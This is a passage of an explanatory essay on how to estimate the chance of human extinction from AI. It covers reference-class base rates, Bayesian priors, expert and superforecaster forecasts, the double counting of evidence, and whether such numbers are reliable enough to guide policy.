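In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander replies to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee AI's effects and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander imagines a defender of Cowen who says that none of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone, so the base rate is about 0%. He answers that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, and the older species disappeared every time, so the base rate is about 100%.

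The choice of prior hardly affects this disagreement.

| Record | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 extinctions after 100 major inventions | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 12 extinctions after 12 more intelligent successors | 96% | 93% |

Superhuman AI would be a major invention, and it might also be a more intelligent successor to humans. Every event belongs to many such groups, each with its own frequency, and probability theory has no rule for choosing among them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it also arises in ordinary forecasting. The psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock notes that a Greek exit from the eurozone would have been the first of its kind, but also a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency.

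The analyst also has to decide which outcome in the past cases corresponds to extinction. Freitas-Groff's data on product defects include three measures of cars going wrong. Manufacturers recalled 58.5% of car models within fifty years, and 8.2% for a defect that could kill, but the chance that an owner dies from a defective part is only about 1 in 27 million.

If she averages the two base rates, her answer still depends mainly on how much weight she gives to the more alarming comparison, and she can't get that weight from either record. With a weight of 10% on the successor species and 90% on the inventions, the Jeffreys figures average 10.1%. With a weight of 1% on the successor species, the average is 1.5%.

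She can still examine how good each comparison is. Alexander's dozen replacements include cases where one species may have evolved into the next, such as *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*. A species that evolves into its successor has not been wiped out in the way people fear AI could wipe out humans. Freitas-Groff left such cases out, which is one reason he could say that no other ape had caused an extinction. The hundred inventions are a weak comparison for a different reason, which is that most of them, such as the plough, gave nobody reason to fear extinction.

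Alexander, whose own estimate of the risk from AI was 33%, offers the dozen replacements to show how easily someone can find a rival base rate. He says people call trading base rates in this way "reference class tennis", and he doesn't think anyone can win it. Choosing a base rate takes as much argument as any other way of thinking about the question.

Alexander also rejects giving extinction a 1 in 100 chance just because it is one of a hundred listed possibilities. A longer list would make the risk look smaller without making anyone safer. He also rejects treating an unproven danger as having a probability of zero. He thinks a person who knows nothing at all about a claim should give it 50%, which resembles the starting point of the Jeffreys prior and has the same weakness.

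Freitas-Groff finds the complaint about tennis informative but not fatal. Some comparisons are better than others, and a wide collection shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his collection, people who put more weight on the fate of other species should worry more about AI. This identifies the comparison that the two sides most need to discuss, though it doesn't settle the argument.

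### Forecasts by experts and forecasters

Another approach is to ask people who have studied the subject and let them weigh the comparisons themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts, other specialists and superforecasters estimated various risks to humanity. Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting competitions. In all, 169 people took part, 89 of them superforecasters, and they spent months trying to change each other's minds. The organisers counted a fall in world population to below 5,000 as extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives these results for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

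| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The two medians differ by a factor of eight, and few participants changed their minds even though the organisers paid people for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many disagreements to broad differences in worldview that went beyond AI. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This has worked for some ordinary questions, but here it could also have rewarded people for guessing the common opinion.

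AI researchers have given higher figures in surveys. Alexander cites one in which the median answer was 5% to 10%. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys by the research group AI Impacts, the median was 5% for a question about future advances in AI and 10% for one about humans being unable to control advanced AI systems. Both questions asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures in which people survive but lose control, so the answers are too high to use as estimates of extinction alone. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more likely to respond.

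These surveys and the tournament record what people thought in 2022 and 2023. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the figures don't show what experts think now.

People also tend to discuss whichever danger has the highest estimate, which biases the estimates they discuss upward. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high* (titotal, 2026) applies the optimizer's curse to such rankings. Suppose ten dangers each have a true risk of 0.1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. At least one estimate is then almost certain to be too high, so the danger at the top of the list will appear to have a risk of 1%. The bias gets worse as the estimates get noisier. An analyst who chose to study AI because it topped such a list should therefore lower the estimate of its risk, but one who would have studied AI anyway has less reason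 to.

### Turning a comparison into a prior

An analyst who uses one of these figures as an informative prior has to decide how much evidence it is worth. The table does this for two of Freitas-Groff's averages, 6.7% for species and 0.12% for known threats once an event has happened. It treats each as the chance that a new category of threatening invention causes extinction, and updates it on nine survivals.

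| Strength of the prior | Other species, starting at 6.7% | Known threats, starting at 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten trials | 3.5% | 0.064% |
| One hundred trials | 6.1% | 0.11% |
| One virtual extinction | 4.2% | 0.12% |

For the last row, the priors are Beta(1, 14) and Beta(1, 819). With a strength of ten trials, they are about Beta(0.67, 9.33) and Beta(0.012, 9.988).

The ten-trial prior for known threats has the same flaw as the prior for the dye. Its value of a is so small that nine survivals cut the estimate by almost half, even though that many are to be expected at a risk of 0.12%. A prior with one virtual extinction is more sensible for a risk this low, and it leaves the estimate almost unchanged.

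The two starting values differ by a factor of 55, and after nine survivals the estimates still differ by a factor of 35 to 55. To choose between them, the analyst has to judge whether the new invention is more like a rival species or an asteroid.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The tournament forecasts should not go through the same calculation, because the people who made them already knew that humanity had survived its past inventions. Suppose the analyst takes the 12% at the upper quartile of AI experts, gives it the strength of one virtual extinction and updates on nine survivals. Her estimate falls to 5.8%, less than half the forecast, though she has added only evidence the experts already had. To use a forecast, she should leave it as it is and update only on evidence that appeared later.

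Overlap between sources is harder to see. Two of Freitas-Groff's figures for known threats come from the power laws that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used. His yearly figure for bioterrorism is eight times theirs because he dropped the assumption that only a tenth of such attacks would lead to extinction, even though he required 8 billion deaths instead of 5 billion. Someone who treated the two reports as independent would count the same extrapolation twice. Nuclear weapons may also be counted both as a known threat and among the nine survivals, though at a risk of 0.12% this would barely affect the result.

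Forecasts can also depend on earlier forecasts. Later forecasters can easily start from the published medians from 2022, so if a new tournament produced similar numbers, part of the agreement might come from people having read the old ones.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on any of these figures for AI. They don't object to such forecasts as research, but they think a government that restricts what people may do must be able to justify the restrictions to those who disagree. They see only three ways to justify a probability.

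A probability could come from past cases, but they think no suitable reference class exists for extinction from AI. In their view, the fate of other species and the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A probability could also come from a reliable theory. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to calculate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nothing comparable exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which a government could rely on only if the forecaster had a good record on similar questions.

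Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can have such a record, even in principle. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1% and so would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. An observer would need about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart confidently by their scores under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A superforecaster's success with elections and wars therefore doesn't show that they can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a much smaller one.

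They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development because of these estimates. They favour policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that restrictions are unnecessary and would make matters worse. The reader agreed that policies should do some good if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if it is high. In his essay, Alexander similarly argues against Cowen that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect it to be fine.

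This reply is persuasive because a government that declines to pay for a precaution is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the cost, whether or not it uses a number. Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated how high the risk would have to be to justify spending $250 billion over a century on strengthening health systems around the world. They found that, even for someone who cares mainly about people alive now and in the near future, the programme would be a cost-effective way to reduce the danger from biotechnology if the yearly risk of extinction were above 1 in 10,000. The 2008 survey implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 4,600, which is above that threshold, and the power law for terrorism gives 1 in 700,000, which is far below it. Neither figure is reliable, but the comparison shows that the case for paying on these grounds depends on whether new technology has made the past a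 poor guide.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is stronger when someone quotes a single figure, such as the experts' 3%, as if it were a measurement. It is strongest when the figure is used to justify burdensome restrictions, because the people who would bear the burden can reasonably ask where the number came from.

Another reader pointed out that forecasts are hard to use in policy because it is unclear which precautions they assume. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it. A forecaster who expected them to succeed would give a low chance of extinction, but that would not mean deflection was unnecessary. Similarly, some superforecasters may have given AI a low risk because they expected governments and companies to take precautions. A government that used their forecasts to justify doing nothing would undermine one of the assumptions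 behind them.
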